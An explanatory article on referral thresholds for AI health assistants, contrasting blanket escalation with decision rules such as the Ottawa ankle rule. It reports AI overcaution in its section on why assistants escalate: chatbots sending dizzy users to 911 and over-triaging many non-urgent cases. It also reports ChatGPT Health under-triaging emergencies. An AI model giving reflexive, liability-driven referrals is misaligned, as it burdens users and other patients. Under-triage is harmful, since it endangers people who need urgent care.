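# Clinical decision rules versus blanket referral in medical advice from AI assistants

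## What decision rules and blanket referral advice are

An AI health assistant is a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, tests or treatment, usually with no clinician in the conversation. When someone describes a symptom, the most important part of the reply is often the disposition, which is the advice about what care to seek and how soon. It can range from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Escalation means advising a person to seek more urgent or more specialised care than they are now receiving.

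A developer can have the assistant decide what care to recommend in two broad ways. Blanket referral, or blanket escalation, means advising urgent or professional care for a symptom regardless of the person's other findings. The alternative is to collect specific findings and apply a clinical decision rule, a short set of findings, derived from patient data, that together indicate an action such as "X-ray" or "no X-ray".

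Many people now put such questions to chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. A quarter of them used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, and 34% for at least one health reason. A poll a few months earlier by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found similar shares, with 27% having looked up symptoms or conditions in the past year and 16% having wanted help deciding whether to seek care. Monthly use of AI for health information rose from 17% of adults in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026, according to a second KFF (2026) poll.

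OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT a healthcare question each day, including questions about insurance and billing. Seven in ten of the US conversations take place outside 8am to 5pm. That is only slightly more than if they were spread evenly around the clock, but it means people are often told to "see a doctor" when only the emergency department is open. About one in five of the AI health users in KFF's March poll gave the price of a visit as a major reason for asking a chatbot, so some of them will struggle to follow advice to seek care.

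### One twisted ankle, two answers

Suppose a healthy 30-year-old rolls an ankle stepping off a kerb. Two hours later they tell an assistant that the outside of the ankle is swollen and sore, and ask whether to go to hospital.

Under blanket escalation, the assistant correctly says that pain and swelling after a twisted ankle can mean a fracture, then tells the person to go to urgent care tonight for an X-ray. It would give the same reply whether the person had walked home on the ankle or had been unable to stand.

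An assistant using a decision rule replies by asking where exactly it hurts, whether it hurts to press on the bone at certain points, and whether the person could take four steps straight after the injury and can do so now. If the answers turn up none of the rule's findings, the assistant advises that an X-ray is unlikely to help and that the person can look after the ankle at home. It adds safety-netting, which means telling the person which changes should make them seek care, how soon and where. If any finding is present, the assistant advises getting an X-ray, as it would under blanket referral. The two policies disagree only about people who have none of the findings.

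The findings come from the Ottawa ankle rule, probably the best-known decision rule in medicine. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, and NHS Scotland's *Ottawa Ankle Rules* list its items as follows.

A person needs an **ankle X-ray** only if they have pain in the malleolar region (around the bony knobs on either side of the ankle) and any one of these:

- bone tenderness along the back edge of the lowest 6 cm of the fibula, or at the tip of the lateral malleolus, the outer knob;
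- bone tenderness along the back edge of the lowest 6 cm, or at the tip, of the medial malleolus, the inner knob;
- inability to bear weight for four steps, both immediately after the injury and in the emergency department.

A person needs a **foot X-ray** only if they have pain in the midfoot and any one of these:

- bone tenderness at the base of the fifth metatarsal, the bone on the outer edge of the foot;
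- bone tenderness at the navicular, a bone on the inner side of the midfoot;
- inability to bear weight for four steps, both immediately after the injury and in the emergency department.

Because the weight-bearing item includes the word "both", someone who could not walk at first but manages four steps later does not meet it. A report of "sore on the outside" does not settle the first item, since tenderness counts only on bone at the named places. A person at home is not "in the emergency department", so an assistant has to substitute "now", which departs from the rule's wording.

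A rule also has a scope, which is the people, settings, time limits, examiners and question for which researchers have validated it. NHS Scotland excludes anyone who is under 18, intoxicated or pregnant, and anyone with a head injury, several painful injuries or reduced sensation from a neurological problem. But Radiopaedia describes the rule as validated in children who normally walk, with caution below age six. The rule covers only whether someone needs an X-ray, not torn ligaments or how soon the X-ray should happen.

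### A thousand injured ankles

A made-up group of 1,000 people with injured ankles can illustrate the four quantities that describe how well a rule like this performs. In this example, 15% of the group have a fracture, and the rule has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 40%. These numbers are rounded but realistic. *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* (Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani, 2006) puts clinically significant fractures at approximately 15% of acute ankle injuries and reports a specificity of 40.5% in the study's 200 patients. Radiopaedia gives a sensitivity of 97.5%.

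| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags (X-ray) | 147 | 510 | 657 |
| Rule clears (no X-ray) | 3 | 340 | 343 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

*Pre-test probability* is the chance that a person has the condition before anyone applies the rule, here 150 in 1,000, or 15%. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the rule flags, here 147 of 150. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the rule clears, here 340 of 850. *Residual risk* is the chance that a person whom the rule clears has the condition, here 3 in 343, or about 0.9%.

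It is easy to confuse the 2% of fractures that the rule misses with the 0.9% risk that a cleared person carries. The second number is the one the person with the sore ankle wants, and it depends on who is asking as well as on the rule. Writing *p* for the pre-test probability:

residual risk = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

With the same sensitivity and specificity, the residual risk is about 0.3% in a group where 5% have fractures and about 2.1% in a group where 30% do. An assistant that quotes the same figure to everybody will therefore be wrong for some of them, even if the rule works exactly as published.

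On the same scale, blanket escalation is a rule with 100% sensitivity and zero specificity. All 1,000 people are sent for an X-ray, so nobody with a fracture is told to stay home. The Ottawa rule sends 657. It spares 340 people without a fracture an unnecessary X-ray but clears 3 people who have one, or roughly 113 people spared for each fracture cleared. Both counts assume that everyone follows the advice. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a late diagnosis does, which cannot be determined from these counts alone.

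A positive result is much weaker evidence than a negative one. Of the 657 people flagged, 147 have a fracture, so being flagged raises the probability only from 15% to about 22%. This imbalance is deliberate. *Clinical decision rules in primary care* (Heerink, Oudega and colleagues, 2023) explains that clinicians prefer rules with high sensitivity because they worry more about missing a diagnosis than about efficiency. To improve on a clinician's judgement, such a rule then has to be more specific, clearing more healthy people while missing no more sick ones.

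Some rules are one-way, meaning a negative result supports doing less but a positive result does not by itself call for doing more. Heerink and colleagues warn that one-way rules can confuse users and end up increasing testing. They contrast them with the two-way Oudega rule for blood clots in the leg, in which a low score leads to a blood test and a high score leads straight to an ultrasound scan. An assistant that treated every positive result from a one-way rule as a reason for urgent care would return to blanket escalation for everyone the rule did not clear.

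### Rules from patient data and protocols from experts

People also ask assistants about dizziness, vomiting, rashes and chest pain, but good decision rules are scarce. Heerink and colleagues found only a few isolated rules in daily use in primary care. Researchers have derived many rules, but only a small subset has undergone proper external validation (a test of the finished rule on patients from other places or times). Very few have had an impact study, which examines what happens to care and outcomes when clinicians use the rule.

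Telephone triage nurses cover a wider range of complaints with consensus protocols, which are triage guidelines that experts write by agreement rather than derive statistically from patient outcomes. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes how a nurse uses one. The nurse picks the guideline for the caller's main complaint and works through its questions, from those for the most urgent level of care down to those for home care. The first "yes" determines the level of care. One question is whether vomit contains red blood or black material, not counting a few red streaks that appeared only once. The set used in the paper, from the US publisher Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content, has 314 guidelines for adults. *Evidence Behind the Schmitt-Thompson Office Hours Protocols*, a page by the vendor ClearTriage, reports that nurses in more than 400 North American call centres use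 the publisher's after-hours protocols for over 20 million calls a year.

Decision rules and protocols both turn answers into an action, but they differ in how their questions were chosen. *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol*, written for a trial of a neck-injury rule, defines a decision rule as a tool derived from original research that combines three or more variables from the history, the physical examination or simple tests. Schmitt-Thompson's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes developing protocols through a survey of the medical literature, evidence "when available", review by a panel of nurses and physicians, and annual updates. That process is a sensible way to cover hundreds of complaints, but it does not produce a sensitivity or a residual risk for each question.

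There is also no agreed standard for testing a triage protocol. *Triage for out-of-hours primary care calls*, a study of a French-language telephone algorithm called SALOMON, used classifications by a team of experts as its gold standard. High agreement with that standard means that nurses sorted calls as the experts would have, but the experts could still be wrong about the patients. *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium* counted a protocol as safe if under-triage (advising less urgent care than the case needs) stayed below 15%, a limit based on expert consensus, guidelines and earlier reports. Outsiders may also be unable to check a protocol's questions. *Telephone triage in out of hours call centres*, an older article, criticised call-centre protocols for being "invariably confidential", and Janiszewski and colleagues still worked under a nondisclosure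 agreement in 2026.

Some studies have measured outcomes for whole telephone services. Haimi (2026) reviewed the literature in *Nurse-Led Telephone Triage in Contemporary Healthcare* and found no apparent rise in deaths, hospital admissions or emergency referrals where nurses had suitable protocols and decision support. Most of the studies were observational, and Haimi did not formally grade their quality. The larger limitation for AI assistants is that the results come from nurses using protocols, so they don't show that a chatbot asking the same questions would be as safe. In its guidance, Schmitt-Thompson expects nurses to add clinical judgement, and holds that medical assistants lack the skills for telephone care even when they have the protocols.

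A tool's label does not show which kind it is. *Clinical decision rules, spinal pain classification and prediction of treatment outcome* criticises a published "diagnosis-based clinical decision rule" for back and neck pain because its criteria came from non-systematic literature reviews and had not been formally derived or validated. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* lists a dozen names in use for such tools. It also reports a distinction between prediction rules, which give a probability and leave the action to the clinician, and decision rules, which recommend the action. If an assistant uses a prediction rule, someone still has to choose the probability at which it escalates.

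### Why assistants tend to escalate

Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-BENCH*, typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT in May 2026. The reply began with self-care advice, then said to call 911 if the dizziness was "new/severe" or came with any of twelve other signs. Taken literally, this would have a large share of the people who ask that question call 911 just because their dizziness is new. ChatGPT left the questions that could have narrowed down the possibilities until the end of its reply.

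AI assistants give blanket referral advice partly because they cannot examine anybody. Haimi notes that physicians who give advice by telephone have the same problem. Part of the Ottawa rule, for example, requires pressing on bone. People also leave out information. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, describes a UK experiment with 1,298 adults in which chatbots identified 95% of conditions from full written scenarios but only 34% when participants described the same scenarios in conversation, often without the details that mattered. If the assistant does not ask for the missing details, referral is the cautious response.

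Missing information cannot be the whole explanation. Janiszewski and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that is no longer the newest, 566 written triage scenarios and told it to treat any finding not mentioned as absent. Without access to the triage protocols, it still over-triaged 44% of the scenarios, meaning that it advised more urgent care than the protocol did. The study did not compare the advice with what happened to real patients, so some of that 44% may reflect disagreement with expert judgment rather than error.

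Fear of blame probably explains part of the lean toward referral. *Assessing patient safety in a pediatric telemedicine setting* notes that medical telephone calls can expose clinicians to malpractice claims, and Heerink and colleagues list fear of litigation as a barrier to using decision rules that is likely to persist. Advisers are more likely to face a complaint for missing a fracture than for recommending an unneeded X-ray. Companies probably face the same incentive when they decide how their assistants should answer, although none of this work tests that directly.

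Assistants also make the opposite error of recommending less urgent care than a patient needs. In a study that Lin reports, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases and under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

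## How much risk justifies sending someone to emergency care

Given the same information, an assistant can usually reduce under-triage only by increasing over-triage. So before choosing a rule, its developer has to decide how many unneeded visits are worth accepting to prevent one miss. That number sets the threshold, the probability of serious illness above which the assistant should send someone to emergency care.

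### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a person has a condition needing emergency care, given everything they have told the assistant. Let *M* be the harm of a miss, meaning that someone with the condition stays at home, and let *U* be the harm of an unneeded visit. Staying at home then has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and going has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *U*. Referral is the better advice when

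*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *U*

The two sides are equal at the threshold, *p*\*, which works out as

*p*\* = *U* ÷ (*U* + *M*)

Pauker and Kassirer brought this idea into medicine in 1975. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) write the same formula as 1 ÷ (*r* + 1), where *r* is *M* ÷ *U*. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to measure either harm on its own.

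Each harm is the difference between two outcomes for the same person. *M* is how much worse off a sick person is for staying at home, which can be much less than the harm of the illness. A broken little toe hurts, but a hospital can do little for it beyond strapping, so *M* is small.

Suppose missing the condition is 200 times as bad as an unneeded visit. The threshold for referral is then 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%, so the assistant should refer someone with a 1% chance of the condition but not someone with a 0.2% chance. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%. At 50 times it rises to 2%, and at 10 times to 9%.

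Few people can say offhand whether a miss is 50 or 200 times as bad, so Nixon and colleagues reverse the formula. They start with a probability, *p*, and calculate the ratio of harms at which acting and not acting are equally good, (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. In one of their examples, a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Antibiotics make sense only if under-treating her is at least 16 times as bad as over-treating her, and they judged that it was not.

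The same check works on a decision rule. In the made-up group of 1,000 injured ankles, a person cleared by the Ottawa rule still has about a 0.9% risk of a fracture, so the rule is worth using for that group only if a missed fracture is less than 113 times as bad as an unneeded X-ray. Anyone who thinks it is 200 times as bad should reject the rule there, despite its 98% sensitivity. For blood clots in the leg, Heerink and colleagues accept a risk of about 1.5% after a low Oudega score and a negative blood test. That is reasonable only if a missed clot is less than about 66 times as bad as an unneeded ultrasound.

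### Comparing a rule with referring everyone

The threshold applies to one person at a time. To compare whole policies, statisticians use *net benefit*, which applies the same ratio to a group:

net benefit = (correct referrals − unneeded referrals × *U* ÷ *M*) ÷ number of people

Referring no one scores zero. A rule is worth using only if it scores higher than both "refer no one" and "refer everyone".

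*Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* covers 40,261 people who contacted NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent problems that are not life-threatening. About 3% of them died or needed organ support within 30 days. NHS 111 directed 15,925 people to an ambulance or urgent assessment, and 890 of them had one of these outcomes. So did 310 of the 24,335 people for whom it advised self-care or non-urgent assessment. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 callers, calculated from these counts.

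| A miss is as bad as | Threshold | Refer everyone | NHS 111 triage | Refer no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unneeded referrals | 0.5% | **25.0** | 20.2 | 0 |
| 50 unneeded referrals | 2.0% | 10.4 | **14.6** | 0 |
| 20 unneeded referrals | 4.8% | −18.7 | **3.4** | 0 |
| 10 unneeded referrals | 9.1% | −67.2 | −15.2 | **0** |

The triage is the best of the three policies when the ratio is between about 17 and 77. Above 77, blanket escalation is better, because the triage correctly clears only 77 people for each one it misses. A developer who chooses 200 to 1 should therefore use a more sensitive rule or refer everyone with these symptoms.

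The calculation treats all 310 bad outcomes among the cleared callers as misses. Some of these people probably became seriously ill only after the call, and urgent assessment would not have saved all the others. The average counted miss is therefore less harmful than a death, which is a reason to use a lower ratio than would be appropriate for a death.

### What an unneeded visit costs

The visitor bears part of *U* in lost time and perhaps money, and other patients bear the rest through crowding. *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding* summarises a study of 995,379 adult admissions at 187 California hospitals, which measured crowding by the number of hours a hospital diverted ambulances. Patients who arrived on a hospital's most crowded days had 5% higher odds of dying there, and their care cost 1% more.

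Long stays in the emergency department are also associated with more deaths. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) report *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025) covers 6.7 million people whose problems did not need immediate care. The odds of dying within 30 days of leaving were 2.1 times as high for those who stayed 12 hours as for those who stayed two. The ONS adjusted for age, earlier illness and many other factors, but it had no data on overcrowding, and some patients stay longer because they need specialist treatment. *Is a Prolonged Emergency Department Stay a Risk for Patient Safety?*, a Finnish study, accepts the link between crowding and short-term deaths but calls the effect of a long stay itself unclear.

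It is harder to say how much of this harm comes from people who did not need to be there. *The effect of low-complexity patients on emergency department waiting times* (2007) used records of all emergency visits in Ontario over a year. In a typical eight-hour period, 16 patients with minor problems arrived and lengthened the average stay of sicker patients by 9.7 minutes, or 4%, according to The Hospitalist's report of a talk by the researcher Michael Schull. That is about 36 seconds per minor patient, and Schull called the total delay clinically insignificant. The 9.7-minute figure may be too low, since delays can carry over into the next eight hours.

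*What impact would reducing low-acuity attendance have on emergency department length* (Squires, Mason and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect in a computer simulation of one English teaching hospital where 20% of visits were minor. Sending those patients to an on-site general practitioner between 9am and 5pm cut sicker patients' stays by an average of 29 minutes. The share of sicker patients whom staff saw within four hours rose from 61% to 67%, still below the 95% target. Four clinicians estimated most of the timings in the model, so the 29 minutes is a rough figure.

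Unneeded visits are also only one cause of crowding. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) links long waits to an estimated 15,860 deaths in England in 2025, but it also reports that 12,906 patients a day occupied a hospital bed despite being fit to leave. One more person with a sore ankle therefore adds very little to anyone's risk. A popular assistant that sends everyone with a sore ankle to hospital could add noticeably more, although none of these studies measured that.

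The evidence on unneeded tests is thin. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber to hospital records. Among people who went to an emergency department on NHS 111's advice, 16% needed admission and 17% got nothing that required the department's facilities. The remaining two-thirds went home after tests, treatment or a referral. Some of those tests were probably unnecessary, but the records don't show which. The researchers also did not measure radiation, which is very low for an ankle X-ray and much higher for a CT scan.

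### When clinicians rechecked NHS 111 referrals

Most NHS 111 call handlers have no clinical training. They work through largely yes-or-no questions in software designed to err on the side of caution, so the service is a useful comparison for a cautious AI assistant. Anderson and Roland (2015), in *Potential for advice from doctors to reduce the number of patients referred*, had four experienced GPs speak by phone to callers whom handlers would have sent to an emergency department. Over four months in 2014, the GPs reviewed 1,474 cases and upheld the referral in 27%. They sent 45% to an out-of-hours clinic or minor injury unit and advised self-care or another option for 28%.

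At £49 per emergency visit, the GPs could have saved about £52,500, while their own time cost £41,400. But this comparison leaves out the cost of the clinic visits they recommended instead. The study also had no outcome data, so nobody knows whether any of the people the GPs redirected were seriously ill. The GPs reviewed only emergency referrals, so they could correct over-triage but could not find under-triage.

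*Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023) examined 98,946 calls that handlers had passed to clinicians, mostly nurses, for a second assessment. The clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% and raised it for 12%. Which clinician took the call predicted a change better than any other factor, even though they all used the same software. A clinician's second opinion is therefore an unreliable standard for judging the handler's assessment.

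Hospital records provide a better test. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone*, linked the same calls to what happened in the next 24 hours. Handlers had marked 70,428 callers as needing care within two hours, and 6,503 of them were admitted to hospital. Clinicians marked only 19,984, of whom 3,592 were admitted. The clinicians therefore spared about 47,500 people an unneeded two-hour deadline but did not give one to about 2,900 who needed admission, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

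Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra wait did, and for many callers the wait was a few hours. Still, about 1.5% of all callers were advised to seek same-day care or something less urgent and then entered hospital within a day. Nearly two-thirds of them left within a day of admission, which suggests that many were not gravely ill.

The evidence from children's calls is more favourable. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) compared 257,486 calls that involved a clinician with 714,735 that did not. Clinicians advised care at home in 31% of calls, compared with 0.9% for handlers alone. Children who stayed home on a clinician's advice were no more likely to need admission if they later went to an emergency department, and they had lower odds of other hospital admissions within a week. The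 researchers adjusted for age, type of problem and deprivation, but clinicians may still have received a different mix of calls.

*The effectiveness of the diversion of patients from an emergency department* reports on 339 Australian patients who were already in the waiting room when staff offered them a video consultation instead. The video service redirected 258 of them, of whom 30 came back to the emergency department within a week and none died within three months. With only 258 people, a true death rate of up to about 1.2% could still produce no deaths.

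### Whether people follow the advice

Under blanket escalation, people may hear "go to hospital" so often that they stop listening. Hua and colleagues raise this concern, but they cite evidence about clinicians who override drug alerts or ignore bedside alarms. Patients plausibly behave similarly, but these studies did not test that.

Many people already don't follow advice to go to an emergency department. In the 2021 Yorkshire data, 69% of adults whom NHS 111 told to go did so within 48 hours. In *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022) found that 43% followed such advice in London, while 81% followed advice to look after themselves. Unlike the Yorkshire study, Nakubulwa and colleagues counted only the first service a caller used, so someone who saw an out-of-hours GP and then went to hospital counts as not following the advice. Their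 records also lacked the advice given in two-thirds of cases. The 81% is less impressive than it looks, because a person can follow self-care advice by doing nothing.

The threshold does not change just because some people ignore the advice. If 60% of people follow advice to go, whatever their risk, a referral prevents 60% of the harm from misses and causes 60% of the harm from unneeded visits, so the two still balance at the same *p*\*. The threshold should rise only if needless referrals make people less likely to go when they are really ill, because that future harm would then be part of *U*.

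### The case for blanket escalation

The most worrying figures for anyone who wants an assistant to refer less also come from Yorkshire. Lewis and colleagues found that about one in ten adults whom NHS 111 directed to self-care or primary care went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Hospitals admitted 37% of those who went, more than twice the rate among people whom NHS 111 had sent there. They admitted nearly 60% of the older people who went despite self-care advice.

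The callers who went to emergency care were not typical, since people who got worse were the most likely to go, and a GP may have referred some of them there. The admissions come to 3.8% of all adults given the same advice. Even so, some callers had serious illness that the questions did not reveal, and an assistant's questions can miss such illness too.

Referral is the right advice when a missing finding leaves a person's risk above the threshold and the assistant cannot obtain that finding. But this depends on the complaint. With better questions and judgement, clinicians on the telephone advised home care for far more children without an apparent rise in admissions.

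The case for blanket referral is strongest when a few hours' delay can lead to death or the loss of a limb. A miss may then be thousands of times as bad as an unneeded visit, so the risk that justifies a visit falls below 0.1%. Even if a decision rule missed no one, researchers would need to follow about 3,000 people it cleared to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate among them was below 0.1%. For complaints this serious, sending everyone may be the best policy available, although some cases will still be missed because many people will not go. The same reasoning does not justify sending everyone with a twisted ankle.

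A GP's surgery can also ring back the next morning, whereas a chatbot usually gets no report of what happened, so nobody corrects a wrong answer. Safety-netting, which means giving clear instructions on when to seek help, can replace some of that follow-up. People do act on their own doubts. Of the Yorkshire adults who went to an emergency department after self-care advice, 87% arrived within four hours of the call. Safety-netting reduces *M* for illnesses that get noticeably worse while doctors can still treat them, but not for those whose first warning is a collapse.

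The remaining argument is liability. This is a real cost, but it falls on the company, and quietly including it in *M* changes the advice. Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad for patients as an unneeded visit, and the company adds the equivalent of 150 more visits for the lawsuit it might face. The threshold falls from 2% to 0.5%. Everyone with a risk between those figures is then sent to hospital to protect the company, and they and other patients bear the burden. A developer that wants this extra margin should at least record it separately, so reviewers can see how many referrals it causes.

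### Who should set the ratio

A missed emergency mainly harms the person asking, while unnecessary referrals harm other patients by crowding emergency departments. The developer has its own liability to consider, which is a good reason not to let it alone choose the acceptable ratio of unnecessary referrals to missed emergencies. A language model shouldn't improvise the ratio in each conversation either, since two people with the same symptoms could then get different advice for no medical reason.

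Nixon and colleagues suggest weighing health, public health and money separately, with the patient where possible, and asking for each whether under-acting is, say, 16 times worse than over-acting. An assistant with millions of users cannot hold that discussion every time. Instead, clinicians who treat the condition, patients who have had it and people who run emergency services could agree on a ratio for each complaint. The developer would then publish the ratio and the threshold that follows from it.

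The ratio has to differ between conditions. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very likely because it can kill quickly, with a suspicious spot in the lung, where they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy. The same applies to referral, and *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study from rural Burkina Faso, explicitly extends the threshold to decisions about sending a patient to a higher level of care.

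Access to care affects the harm from both unneeded visits and missed emergencies. If the nearest hospital is a day's travel away, an unneeded visit is far more burdensome, but a missed emergency is also far more dangerous, because a person who gets worse at home is a day from help. The threshold for referral could therefore be higher or lower than elsewhere, and has to be worked out locally. Local waits matter too. In January 2026, nearly one in 20 visits to England's major emergency departments lasted a day or more, according to BMJ Group's *Extreme A&E waits causing patient harm, say experts* (2026).

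The alternative to hospital is often a clinic visit. Anderson and Roland's GPs sent more people to a clinic than to self-care, and for those callers *M* was only the extra harm of going to the clinic first. The alternative also depends on the time. At 3pm on a weekday it may be a GP appointment the same afternoon, but at 3am on a Sunday it may be waiting more than a day, so the same symptoms can justify going to hospital on the Sunday but not on the weekday.

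## How a rule is derived

An assistant can use a risk threshold only if it can tell who falls below it. Decision rules come from derivation studies, in which researchers record many findings about each patient, learn who had the condition, and look for a short set of findings that separates those patients from the rest. The published paper usually gives enough detail for readers to judge the study.

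### The original Ottawa study

Ian Stiell, a Canadian emergency physician, began the Ottawa ankle rule as a master's thesis. "We just ordered the x-rays," he recalls of that period in *Dr. Ian Stiell’s emergency department rulebook*, a profile by CIHR, Canada's national funder of health research. The habit was wasteful, but it let researchers learn the outcome for most patients.

*A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992) describes a five-month study at two university hospitals. Doctors piloted it on 155 adults with blunt ankle injuries and then enrolled 750 more. Before each X-ray, the doctor recorded 32 findings on a standard form. The table gives the results for the rules derived from these findings. The counts of cleared patients were calculated from the published percentages, and the percentages for the foot come from Core EM, an emergency medicine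 teaching site.

| | Ankle | Foot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients X-rayed | 689 | 230 |
| Significant fractures | 70 | 32 |
| Fractures the rule flagged | 70 | 32 |
| Patients the rule cleared | 248 | 49 |
| Specificity | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| X-rays avoided | 36.0% | 21.3% |

For the ankle, the researchers kept three findings besides pain near the malleoli: age 55 or over, bone tenderness at the back edge or tip of either malleolus, and inability to bear weight both after the injury and in the emergency department. For the foot, they kept midfoot pain with bone tenderness at the base of the fifth metatarsal or at either of two midfoot bones, the navicular and the cuboid.

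Hospitals now use a slightly different version, which has no age or cuboid item and adds weight-bearing to the foot rule. The researchers refined the rules in *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993). A developer who copies a rule from its derivation paper may therefore be copying a version that the researchers have since replaced.

### Choosing an outcome that matters

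According to Core EM, the Ottawa researchers counted a chip of bone pulled off by a ligament as a significant fracture only if it was larger than 3 mm, roughly the size at which their hospitals would apply a plaster splint. An assistant that clears someone with this rule can therefore say that a fracture needing treatment is unlikely, but not that nothing is broken.

For other conditions, the choice of outcome is more open to debate. *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage* (Hess, Wells and colleagues, 2008) reviewed earlier rules for chest pain and found that some predicted only heart attacks, while others added unstable angina, death or procedures to reopen an artery. A rule derived for heart attacks alone can clear someone who needs an artery reopened the next week and still count as correct. The study's own outcome was a heart attack, death from a cardiac or unknown cause,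 or a procedure to reopen an artery, all within 30 days.

Some outcomes partly measure what doctors decided. Thiruganasambandamoorthy, Stiell and colleagues (2014), in *Risk stratification of adult emergency department syncope patients*, criticise a study of syncope (fainting) that counted readmission to hospital as a bad outcome. Doctors readmit some people out of caution, so a rule derived this way will partly reproduce that caution. They also object to including patients whose serious illness was already obvious in the emergency department. Doctors can identify these patients without a rule, so including them makes the rule look more useful than it is, and it then does badly elsewhere.

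### Recording the findings and enrolling the patients

The Ottawa doctors filled in their forms before the X-ray because a doctor who has seen a fracture is more likely to remember the bone as tender. Knowing the bone was tender can also bias the reading of an X-ray, so the radiologist was not told what the doctors had found. Many studies are less careful, or at least don't report taking these precautions. Hess and colleagues found 14 chest-pain studies that collected findings on a purpose-made form, but only four explicitly reported doing so without knowing the outcome.

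Each finding also needs a definition that another person could apply. Earlier syncope studies all used an "abnormal ECG" (heart tracing) as a finding, but Thiruganasambandamoorthy and colleagues show that the definition varied between studies. An otherwise normal rhythm of 40 beats a minute was abnormal in one study and normal in another.

Ideally, researchers enrol every eligible patient. If busy doctors skip the people who are obviously fine, the study will overstate how common fractures are and probably understate how many people the rule can clear. The 1993 refinement used a convenience sample (patients whom the staff happened to enrol), but its first stage included 1,032 of 1,130 eligible patients, or 91%. The missing patients could not have changed the results much unless they were very unusual or included several missed fractures.

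A worse design is to pick 100 patients with fractures and 100 without. Researchers can still compare the two groups, but they have fixed the fracture rate at 50%, so the study cannot estimate a patient's residual risk of fracture.

Researchers also exclude some people on purpose. The Ottawa study left out anyone who was under 18, was pregnant, or had an injury more than ten days old, so it provides no evidence about how well the rule works for them.

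### Whether two examiners agree

A finding is not much use if it depends on who examines the patient. To check this, a second doctor examines some of the same patients without knowing what the first one found. Counting how often they agree is not enough, because two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. *Kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of patients on whom the examiners agreed, and *P*ₑ is the share on whom they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them reports the finding. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

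Suppose two doctors press on the same 100 ankles. Both report tenderness in 30 and no tenderness in 50, and they disagree about 20, so *P*ₒ is 0.80. Each doctor reports tenderness in 40 ankles, so by chance they would both report tenderness in 0.4 × 0.4 of cases and both report none in 0.6 × 0.6, which makes *P*ₑ 0.52. Kappa is then 0.28 ÷ 0.48, or 0.58.

The Ottawa researchers required a kappa of at least 0.6, as did Thiruganasambandamoorthy and colleagues for syncope, so this finding would fall just short. The same 80% agreement would give an even lower kappa for a rarer finding. If each doctor reported it in only ten patients, and never the same patients, they would still agree on 80 of the 100. But chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa would be −0.11.

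In the review by Hess and colleagues, only one earlier chest-pain study had tested whether examiners agreed, and it did not report kappa for the findings considered. Even a high kappa applies only to the kind of examiner who took part. If two emergency physicians agree about bone tenderness, a person pressing on their own ankle still might not agree with either of them.

### Recursive partitioning

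The Ottawa researchers built their rule with *recursive partitioning*. The software splits patients on whichever finding best separates those with fractures from those without, then keeps splitting the resulting groups until further splits aren't worth making. Researchers can set it to count a missed fracture as much worse than an unneeded X-ray, so that it keeps adding findings until the rule identifies every fracture.

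The table uses a made-up group of 200 people with injured ankles, 20 of whom have a fracture. Each row adds one finding to the rule.

| The rule flags anyone with | Fractures caught | Unneeded X-rays | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bone tenderness | 16 of 20 | 70 of 180 | 80% | 61% |
| or inability to bear weight | 19 of 20 | 95 of 180 | 95% | 47% |
| or age 55 and over | 20 of 20 | 108 of 180 | 100% | 40% |

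Adding weight-bearing catches three more fractures but leads to 25 more unneeded X-rays, or about eight per fracture. Adding age catches the last fracture but leads to 13 more. That is worthwhile if a missed fracture is more than 13 times as bad as an unneeded X-ray, and most people would probably agree that it is.

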